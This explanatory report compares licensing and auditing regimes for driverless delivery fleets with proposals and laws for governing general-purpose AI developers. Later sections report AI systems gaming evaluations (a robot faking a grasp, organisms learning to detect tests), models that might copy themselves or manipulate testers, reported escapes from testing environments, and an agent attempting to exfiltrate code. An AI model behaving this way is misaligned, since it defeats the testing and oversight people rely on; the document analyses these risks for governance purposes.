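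Passenger services need a further permit, and for taxi-like services the local licensing authority must consent. In London that authority is Transport for London (TfL), which runs the city's public transport. In a letter from the transport department, *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, Connick (2026) explains that a national agency grants the permits so that safety standards stay consistent, while local bodies consider local effects. The London Assembly Transport Committee argues in *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) that TfL should be able to grant permits itself. According to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers* (2026), the committee also wants TfL to limit fleet size. None of these controls would apply to delivery vans, which don't need the passenger permit.

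The first permits will last only about 12 to 18 months, although the law allows up to five years, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026). A short permit requires a new review of a company that may have grown tenfold since the last one. But nobody yet knows how well the system works. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying passengers in London in September 2026 with a licensed driver in every car. Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no operator in the city had by then completed the first stage of the driverless permit.

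### The UN and Chinese rules for makers

The British pilot scheme follows an earlier draft of the UN regulation approved in June 2026, so its procedure is a good guide to the audit of a maker's safety management system. Assessors audit the company's processes and check that staff use them. They then examine the safety case and its supporting evidence, and finally run some of their own tests on roads and tracks and in simulation.

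An assessor can look well beyond the finished vehicle and ask how the maker decided that thirty seconds was a reasonable wait for an assistant, and what it does when it learns that customers take ten minutes. But the maker can require its customers to hire staff only through a contract or a limit built into the van.

China's first compulsory national standard for highly automated vehicles is similar. It requires car makers to manage safety from design through to operation on the road, and to test their systems in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads (Cheng, 2026, *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*). The standard takes effect in July 2027.

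An earlier Chinese document, the transport ministry's December 2023 trial guide for automated transport services, deals with staffing more directly. It allows fully driverless taxis to rely on remote safety staff in designated areas, provided there is at least one staff member for every three cars.

That ratio would require 334 people on duty for 1,000 vans. In the earlier example, the vans sent 250 requests an hour, each taking three minutes, and 12 assistants fell behind. By the same queueing formula, 16 would have kept the average wait to about 14 seconds. The Chinese ratio suits people who watch over the cars, which is more work than answering requests. If the 334 only answered requests, most would have nothing to do on an ordinary day, though in a blackout they could answer 300 vans at once. A fixed ratio is easy to inspect and gives plenty of spare capacity, but it removes much of the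 reason to build vans that need less help.

### California and the US federal government

The California DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. Companies that carry passengers also need a permit from the state's utilities commission. According to SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025), an applicant to the DMV defines the conditions in which its vehicles can operate and certifies for itself that they can do so safely. Neither agency had set minimum safety performance standards at the time.

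California added new ways to regulate driverless-car companies in 2026. Since July, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The notice carries no fixed fine, but the company must report it to the DMV, which can use it as evidence when deciding what to do about the permit. Emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must send the instruction to its fleet within two minutes. The DMV can restrict a fleet's size, roads or hours without suspending the whole permit, as it did with its freeway order against Waymo.

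Federal law gives NHTSA much less control over operators. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal standards set no minimum for how well the software drives. NHTSA can order a recall for a safety defect in a vehicle, but an understaffed control room isn't a vehicle defect.

NHTSA has more influence over a maker whose vehicle needs an exemption from the ordinary standards. In 2020, it exempted a small driverless delivery vehicle made by Nuro from rules on mirrors and windscreens. It limited Nuro to 5,000 vehicles over two years and required the company to report on its operations and consult the communities it served. A maker of vans that met the standards would have faced none of these conditions, even if it used the same software.

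Tesla's Cybercab has raised the question of what happens when a company doesn't ask for an exemption. ntv's *US-Behörde knöpft sich Teslas Robotaxis vor* (2026) reported in September that federal authorities were investigating the cars, which were already driving in Texas without steering wheels or pedals. According to ntv, the cars needed an exemption for this, and Tesla could face heavy penalties. The dispute concerns the car's equipment, so even if Tesla loses, the ordinary standards wouldn't specify how many remote staff it must employ. NHTSA could, however, attach operating conditions to an exemption, as it did with Nuro.

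### San Francisco's proposal for staged permits

The SFCTA has proposed letting companies expand in five stages, each with limits on fleet size, area, hours, speed and weather. A company would move up after driving enough miles with good enough results, and a regulator could move it back down. The proposal is a concept, not law, and it concerns passenger services, but a city could adapt it for deliveries. The caps depend on population, and the table shows them for a city of one million people.

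| Stage | Largest fleet | Miles needed to enter | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | 400 | None | All day |
| Driverless pilot | 200 | 2 million with a driver | Evening |
| Commercial, first phase | 400 | 1 million driverless | Evening |
| Commercial, second phase | 2,000 | 2 million driverless | Midday and evening |
| Commercial, third phase | 4,000 | 5 million driverless | All day |

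The required miles would not delay a busy company for long. If each of 200 vans drove 50 miles an evening, the fleet would complete its first million driverless miles in 100 days. With 400 vans, it would complete the second million in another 50 days. The delivery company could therefore have its 1,000 vans on the road about five months after the pilot began.

Those miles are also too few to show that the vans rarely kill anyone. The proposed limit is 1.33 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers. A fleet with ten times that death rate would cause an average of 0.67 deaths in 5 million miles, so it would have about an even chance of causing none. By contrast, a single minor collision in the first 309,000 driverless miles put the SFCTA's simulated company over the limit for property damage. The SFCTA acknowledges this kind of problem by distinguishing between proving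 safety, which needs far more data, and managing the public's exposure to risk while the data come in.

The proposal is better at detecting overload. It limits how often vehicles stop unexpectedly in a traffic lane for more than two minutes, and how often they obstruct emergency crews. In the second commercial phase, the limit for these lane stops is 25,000 per 100 million miles, so a fleet of 1,000 vans that each drive 50 miles a day would be allowed about 1,125 in a quarter. On the evening when 12 assistants faced 250 requests an hour, waits would exceed two minutes after the first 48 minutes, and about 800 vans would wait longer than that during the rest of the four hours. If all of them were in traffic lanes, two such evenings would break the quarterly limit, and the regulator could discover that the company had too few staff without a rule about staffing.

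### Uber's conditions for partner fleets

A private company can also act as a gatekeeper. Customers book many driverless cars through Uber's app, and Uber (2025) sets out what it expects of the companies that run them, including those that deliver goods. Uber reviews each company's organisation, vehicle and operations. Its review of remote assistance includes training, expected response times, maximum hours and breaks. Partners demonstrate their service on site before they join, then report collisions, traffic citations and complaints every month.

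Uber's review of its partners covers more of a company's daily work than most of the laws do, and it can screen out a partner that has no plan for a stranded fleet. But Uber doesn't check the evidence behind a partner's claims or hold all partners to one standard, and it leaves responsibility for safety with them. Uber also earns more when its partners accept more orders, so it has less reason than a public regulator to turn away a partner that accepts many.

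### What could each regime do about the delivery company?

Suppose the delivery company is accepting too many evening orders for its 12 assistants. The table compares what each regime could do about it.

| Regime | Limit the work? | Require more assistants? | Evidence and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| British pilot order | Yes, it lists each van and can carry other conditions | Yes, as a condition | Audit before launch, some incidents reported within 24 hours; officials can revoke it |
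| British operator licence | Probably, through conditions | Probably | Detailed rules still to come |
| UN and Chinese rules for makers | No | Only through the maker's own procedures | Audits of the maker |
| California DMV permit | Yes, by restricting the fleet | Possibly, as a condition | Police notices and incident reports; days or weeks |
| US federal standards | Only if the van needs an exemption | Not for an ordinary van | Crash reports and defect investigations; often months |
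| San Francisco's proposal | Yes, by stage | Not directly, but it limits long stops | Regular performance data |
| Uber's conditions | Only orders through its app | As a condition of joining | Monthly figures |

None of these regimes has a standard cap on orders. Most caps apply to vehicles, so a company with a fixed number of vans can still raise its deliveries from 30 to 40 per van per day. A better condition would tie orders to waiting times, for instance by requiring the company to stop accepting orders whenever more than 5% of requests in the past 15 minutes have waited over 30 seconds.

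Speed is a difficulty for all of them. The DMV restricted Waymo six days after its cars entered a freeway closure, and it suspended Cruise 22 days after the crash. Those are quick decisions for a government, but the queue in the example becomes dangerous within an hour, so a regulator can't intervene in time. It can require the company to act and check afterwards that it did. Another difficulty in California is that the DMV gives its permits to the manufacturer of the driving system. If the delivery company bought its vans from another firm, the DMV would have to reach the operations director through the manufacturer.

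Checking is the hard part, because a long queue isn't a collision or a traffic offence and may never appear in an incident report. The regulator would need the company's waiting times and a reason to believe they are accurate.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether auditors report the truth comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

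Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for 233 of 473 factories, chosen at random. The other 240 kept the old system. For two years, the regulator randomly assigned auditors to the 233 factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards, and in the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

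Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers' measurements put the share at 59%. An implausible number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the rules. Some auditors worked under both systems during the same period and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from the system rather than the auditors.

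The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. This was a modest drop overall, and the largest reductions came from the worst polluters. Honest reports presumably gave those factories a reason to fear the regulator, which could close a plant or cut off its electricity.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Smoke is also easier to measure than good management. An engineer can return to a chimney a few weeks later and take another reading, but repeating an interview about safety culture wouldn't expose a lie as clearly. The delivery company's waiting times are easier to check than its safety culture. An auditor could compare the company's figures with the records stored in a random sample of vans, or have a van send a test request at eight in the evening and time the answer.

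More auditing isn't enough by itself. In a later experiment, Duflo and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate at which the same regulator inspected some factories, with the extra visits chosen at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's inspectors had been better than chance at picking out the worst offenders, which suggests that they should keep some freedom to follow their suspicions.

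### The PIP breast implants

Gujarat's auditors knew what they were hiding, but in Europe's best-known failure of a medical device audit, the auditor seems to have been deceived. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. It had European certification for implants filled with medical-grade silicone but filled many of them with a cheaper, unapproved industrial silicone.

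PIP chose and paid its notified body, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, which assessed the design documents and PIP's quality management system. According to a 2017 judgment of the European Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. TÜV Rheinland never ordered tests of the implants or examined the business records. The purchase records would have shown that PIP was buying far too little of the approved silicone for the number of implants it sold.

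French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. A British expert group later found that PIP implants were at least twice as likely to rupture as other brands, though it found no evidence of a long-term health risk. A French court sent the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to prison for fraud.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to investigate if they saw evidence that a device might not comply with the rules. The European Union has since made surprise audits compulsory at least once every five years for each manufacturer of devices in the higher risk classes. One surprise audit in five years is infrequent for a factory and far too infrequent for a control room where staffing changes every night.

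The PIP case shows that an audit of procedures can reveal little about a company that lies. It's less clear that the audits failed because PIP paid the auditor. TÜV Rheinland may have followed a weak procedure in good faith, and an auditor paid by the state would have missed the same silicone if it had announced its visits and didn't read the invoices.

### Do safety management systems make companies safer?

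Most companies are not frauds, so it also matters whether adopting a safety management system makes an honest company safer. Thomas (2012) reviewed the evidence for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau in *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* and found few good studies. They generally linked well-run systems with better safety, but their results differed on which parts made the difference. Robson and colleagues (2007), who reviewed similar systems for workplace safety, also found mostly favourable results but considered the evidence too weak to recommend for or against the systems.

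Careful companies may be more likely to adopt such a system. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) used American injury records to try to separate this tendency from the effect of the system itself. Workplaces certified under a widely used safety standard were already safer than others, but after certification they had about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable workplaces without it. If the comparison was fair, that is a useful improvement.

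However, everyday injuries are a poor guide to rare disasters. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel concluded that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its dangerous processes were also under control. A delivery company could likewise reduce injuries at its depots while its assistants fell further behind on their work.

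### Paperwork, missing data and small firms

Critics of these systems worry most that paperwork will take the place of safety work. In 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had completed a safety case for this type of aircraft shortly before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the main contractor had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% unclassified, and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was among those they had mishandled.

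Haddon-Cave wanted shorter safety cases that concentrate on the main risks. Inspectors can also spend less time on documents and more with the people who are supposed to use them. An expert panel that reviewed Boeing for the FAA in 2024 did this through interviews and surveys. It found that many employees didn't understand Boeing's safety management system and that the procedures kept changing, which it couldn't have learned from the manual alone.

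A city that doesn't know how many miles a fleet has driven can't calculate any of the rates in the proposed permits. The SFCTA reports that driverless taxis in San Francisco made 400,731 trips in December 2024, but Waymo then stopped disclosing local trip numbers. The companies asked the utilities commission to keep much of their other data confidential, and some of those requests had been under review for more than three years. Companies have legitimate trade secrets and passengers' privacy to protect, but total mileage and a count of long stops reveal little about either. The SFCTA proposes standard public reports that contain no personal information.

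Small firms have a different complaint, which is that audits cost them more per vehicle. If preparing for an audit costs $200,000 whatever the size of the company, a firm with 1,000 vans pays $200 per van, but a firm with 10 vans pays $20,000 per van, which could keep a new company out of the market. Established operators might then welcome strict licensing because it protects them from competition. The British call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, therefore asks for requirements that don't discourage new entrants.

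Regulators can ask less of a company with a small fleet, since it exposes fewer people to danger, but they should end that concession as the fleet grows. ValuJet was still a small airline when the FAA certified it. A company that qualified with 10 vans should have to qualify again well before it reaches 1,000.

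## The same dispute over general-purpose AI models

A regulator who licenses a fleet of vans knows what the vans are for, but a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, has no fixed job. One customer uses it to summarise contracts, another to write software, and the developer learns about many uses only after release. Suppose the delivery company builds a new dispatch system around such a model. The developer may have tested the model on thousands of tasks, but its staff don't know about the thirty-second limit on waits for a remote assistant. None of their tests shows how many evening orders twelve assistants can support.

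A general-purpose model largely lacks U, the set of assumed conditions of use. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that its developer can hardly carry out the first five of their eight engineering steps, from describing the environment to validating requirements, so whoever builds an application has to do this work. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the assessment of a system in its context of use "downstream" safety. "Upstream" safety concerns dangers that don't depend on one application, such as a model explaining how to make bombs or evading human control. The dispute is largely about how much upstream work can achieve.

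### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious upstream proposal would have developers prove that their systems are safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of harm, that other people can audit.

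Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't give this assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also apply only while conditions resemble the test. A driverless car that has covered a million miles safely may become less safe if human drivers learn to drive more aggressively around it. They compare AI today with bridge building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within a decade. Better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade.

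Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the proposal covers only three of their eight steps: the environment, the safety requirements and verification. It does not explicitly include hazard analysis, requirements validation or the assurance case, which they consider the most important and failure-prone parts. For example, a verifier could prove that the delivery company's dispatch system assigns every order to a suitable van, but the queue for assistants could still grow because nobody included the assistants in the world model.

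The definition of guaranteed safe AI already partly addresses this criticism, since it requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. But engineers would still need a method, such as hazard analysis, for finding what they had left out.

Other critics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough. Supporters reply that the model doesn't have to be exact, provided its errors are on the safe side. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. Engineers can also monitor the system in service and switch to a simpler backup when events differ from the model's predictions. A guarantee could expire after a short period, so the system shuts down unless somebody verifies it again. Supporters add that every approach to safety depends on assumptions, and that they at least write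 theirs down for others to check.

These are good answers for an electricity grid or a supply chain. Supporters concede that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Critics find this frustrating because supporters cite general-purpose AI to argue that the work is urgent, but narrow, well-understood systems to argue that it is feasible. The dispatch system would be a fairly promising candidate, since orders, vans and waiting times are easy to model. But the company has already supplied the missing U by choosing a particular use, so the proof would cover that application and not the model in general.

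### Whether a model can be safe by itself

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, asking whether a model is safe makes sense only in a specific context. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the reader to a harmful web page or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. A model that writes it has no access to the web page, so it could reliably avoid helping criminals only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences outside the model, for instance in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

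They make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They first listed intimate images made without consent too, then withdrew that exception because a model can't detect whether the person consented. But they accept that a developer may reasonably block all nude images, since that restricts users much less than blocking all emails.

This concession makes the dispute a question of degree. A safeguard inside the model works well if the developer can accept refusing a whole category of requests, and badly if harmless and harmful requests look alike. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, similarly argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system. The phishing example also depends on the model only writing text. An AI agent that builds the false login page and sends the messages has much more of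 the context, although a careful criminal could divide the job between several accounts.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, want regulators to concentrate on the deployed system and its application. They would treat the model as an untrusted component and require independent checks on what it does. They admit that this is difficult when the model performs nearly all of the system's functions, because correct behaviour is then hard to define. Their advice depends on their view that superintelligent AI is far off. Someone who expects it soon has more reason to worry about the model before anyone builds an application with it.

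### Harm before release

In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Rick Korzekwa (2023) describes how a company usually builds a product, evaluates it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. He gives two reasons for not relying on this process for advanced AI.

An evaluation may not reveal how a system will behave later. In one experiment, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot to grasp an object. It learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. In another, a researcher tested simulated organisms in a separate environment and removed any that reproduced faster than their parents. The population evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it. Nobody intended the deception in these experiments, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote their test-detecting software deliberately.

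Korzekwa's other reason is that an AI system can do harm before anyone releases it. A faulty brake line doesn't endanger the public until the car is on the road, but a capable AI system might copy itself to other computers or manipulate its testers while it is still under development. This was largely a forecast in 2023. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, has since referred to incidents in which models escaped their developers' testing environments. These incidents support his point that release is too late to start regulating, though they don't show how much harm would follow.

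He thinks product rules may be useful alongside other measures. But if the danger begins during development, a regulator has to examine the company while it is building the model.

### Regulating the developer as a company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes rules for large developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Its illustrative threshold would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing such AI.

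Many proposals instead select models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, often with a threshold of 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that in 2024 OpenAI released a small model, o1-mini, which beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below this threshold. Part of its ability came from extra computation while answering. Lawmakers could select models directly by their dangerous abilities, but developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities.

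Some dangers also lie outside any single model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm badly, fail to vet new employees or quietly abolish an internal safety body. It might also create a new danger by connecting two of its systems, a capable agent with little information about biological weapons and a weaker model with a lot.

They compare frontier AI with medicines and banks. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of what its maker does next, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product dangerous. They think frontier AI is more like the bank, because attackers keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards and the developer has to keep responding. Most large developers also run their models for customers, so, like Waymo, they are both maker and operator.

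A spending threshold is easier to apply than a technical one and spares small firms. It would miss a company that later reached the same abilities while spending less, and businesses that only use other companies' models. The threshold determines only which companies to regulate, and Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what duties those companies would have.

### A hazard analysis of an AI company

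One way to choose those duties is to analyse the company as a control structure. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies Leveson's method to an imaginary AI developer whose researchers use an AI agent to run experiments on confidential code. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy. Mylius drew the system boundary around the whole company, including the researchers, the monitoring software, a human auditor and the team that can shut the agent down. The loss he examined was the theft of the company's intellectual property.

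In one scenario, the security team detects an attempt to send code outside the company but delays the shutdown so that important research can finish. Mylius found that the delay had several organisational causes. Business goals conflicted with the security procedure, and the security staff lacked the authority to enforce a shutdown against the heads of research. The team wrongly believed that closer monitoring would be enough, and managers underestimated the damage from a theft compared with the harm from delaying the research. The delivery company's operations director faces much the same choice when orders exceed staffing.

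The analysis identifies plausible causes, but it can't show how common they are, because it examined no real company. Mylius also says other systematic methods might have found the same causes. He complains that AI developers don't describe using any such method. Their published safety frameworks mention workshops, expert discussions and forecasting.

He also gives some evidence of how much work STPA takes. Two Google engineers applied it part-time for five months to improve a service's reliability, and they found defects that, if caught earlier, would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents.

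### The laws in Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, who use them at work. For high-risk uses such as recruitment, the provider must manage risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

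The Act partly addresses the missing U. A company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can become its provider, with the provider's duties. If the delivery company used one to evaluate its remote assistants' performance, a use on the high-risk list, it might have to do the risk analysis itself. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including giving technical information to the businesses that build on their models. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks.

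American states have concentrated on developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This last duty partly meets Korzekwa's objection. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the law does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models. It would therefore not cover the delivery company's dispatch system.

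Illinois's governor signed a similar law on 6 July 2026 that also requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment.

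The auditor must assess whether the company has given the senior staff responsible for compliance enough authority to do their job. This assessment could reveal the lack of authority in Mylius's scenario. The bill also protects employees who report serious dangers and requires an internal channel through which they can report anonymously.

In both states, however, the auditor or regulator mainly compares the company's conduct with a framework that the company wrote, so a developer can reduce its risk of a violation by promising less. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter federal rules, objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It adds that the three leading developers have each weakened or worked around their own commitments in the past two years.

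### Fines and stronger sanctions

New York and Illinois both set a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York had originally planned $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The European Union can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table compares these amounts for a company at the American threshold and for one with about $50 billion in revenue, the scale of a leading developer.

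| Maximum fine | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois, first violation ($1 million) | 0.2%, or about 18 hours of revenue | 0.002%, or about 11 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, later violation ($3 million) | 0.6%, or about 2 days | 0.006%, or about 32 minutes |
| New York's original first fine ($10 million) | 2%, or about 7 days | 0.02%, or just under 2 hours |
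| European Union | Slightly over 3%, because the €15 million figure applies | 3%, or $1.5 billion |

Suppose that finishing a required safety assessment would delay a new model by a week and cost the company 1% of that week's revenue. The larger company would lose about $9.6 million by waiting, so it would save money by releasing the model early even if it were sure to be fined $1 million. The smaller one would lose about $96,000, so a 10% chance of the same fine, an expected loss of $100,000, would be enough to make waiting cheaper.

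The $1 million maximum fine also looks low by Becker's measure, which is the harm done. The state laws concern incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If a violation raises the chance of a $1 billion accident by one in a thousand, it does $1 million of harm on average. The maximum fine is just enough to match that harm if detection is certain, and too small otherwise.

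New York also forbids a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts but includes no evidence about safety, so the requirement is closer to registration than to an operator licence. The stated penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns in less than a second. The RAISE Act gives injured people no new right to sue, but it leaves their existing rights unchanged. The European Commission can go further and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

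The strongest American sanction, blocking a model's release, is outside these state laws. ARI (2026) reports that the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier models, using criteria it hasn't specified. A blocked release can cost a developer far more than $1 million. But a company that doesn't know the criteria can't tell which of its practices to change, so the threat may do little to improve them. Lawfare reports that officials are also considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers. The organisation would enforce the rules itself, and a company could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court.

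### Where the comparison with vehicle fleets breaks down

A developer that runs a model on its own servers resembles a fleet operator. A fault reaches every customer, a single update can correct it, and managers decide how many people investigate misuse and how quickly to expand. The evidence on delegated inspectors, paid auditors and cost pressure is relevant to those decisions.

The comparison with vehicles is less helpful on deliberate misuse. A regulator can use a van's past trips to estimate its future safety, because a fault that appears once in a million trips should keep appearing at about that rate. If one in a million attempts gets past a model's safeguards, an attacker who uses a program to make a million independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding. The attacker can then publish the method, and the one-in-a-million rate no longer applies to anyone who copies it. A developer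 can therefore learn little from harmless conversations about how a model will withstand someone who is searching for a weakness.

Responsibility for a general-purpose model is also divided among more companies. The delivery company controls its vans' orders and staffing and which streets they use, so a regulator can put conditions on one operator. But a single model may serve thousands of businesses, each with its own conditions of use. The developer can't inspect all their operations, and most of them have no way to examine the model.

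Withdrawing a model may also be impossible. California could order Waymo's cars off its freeways because Waymo still controlled them. But some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, which lets anyone download and run the models. A regulator can then punish the developer or forbid its next release, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.
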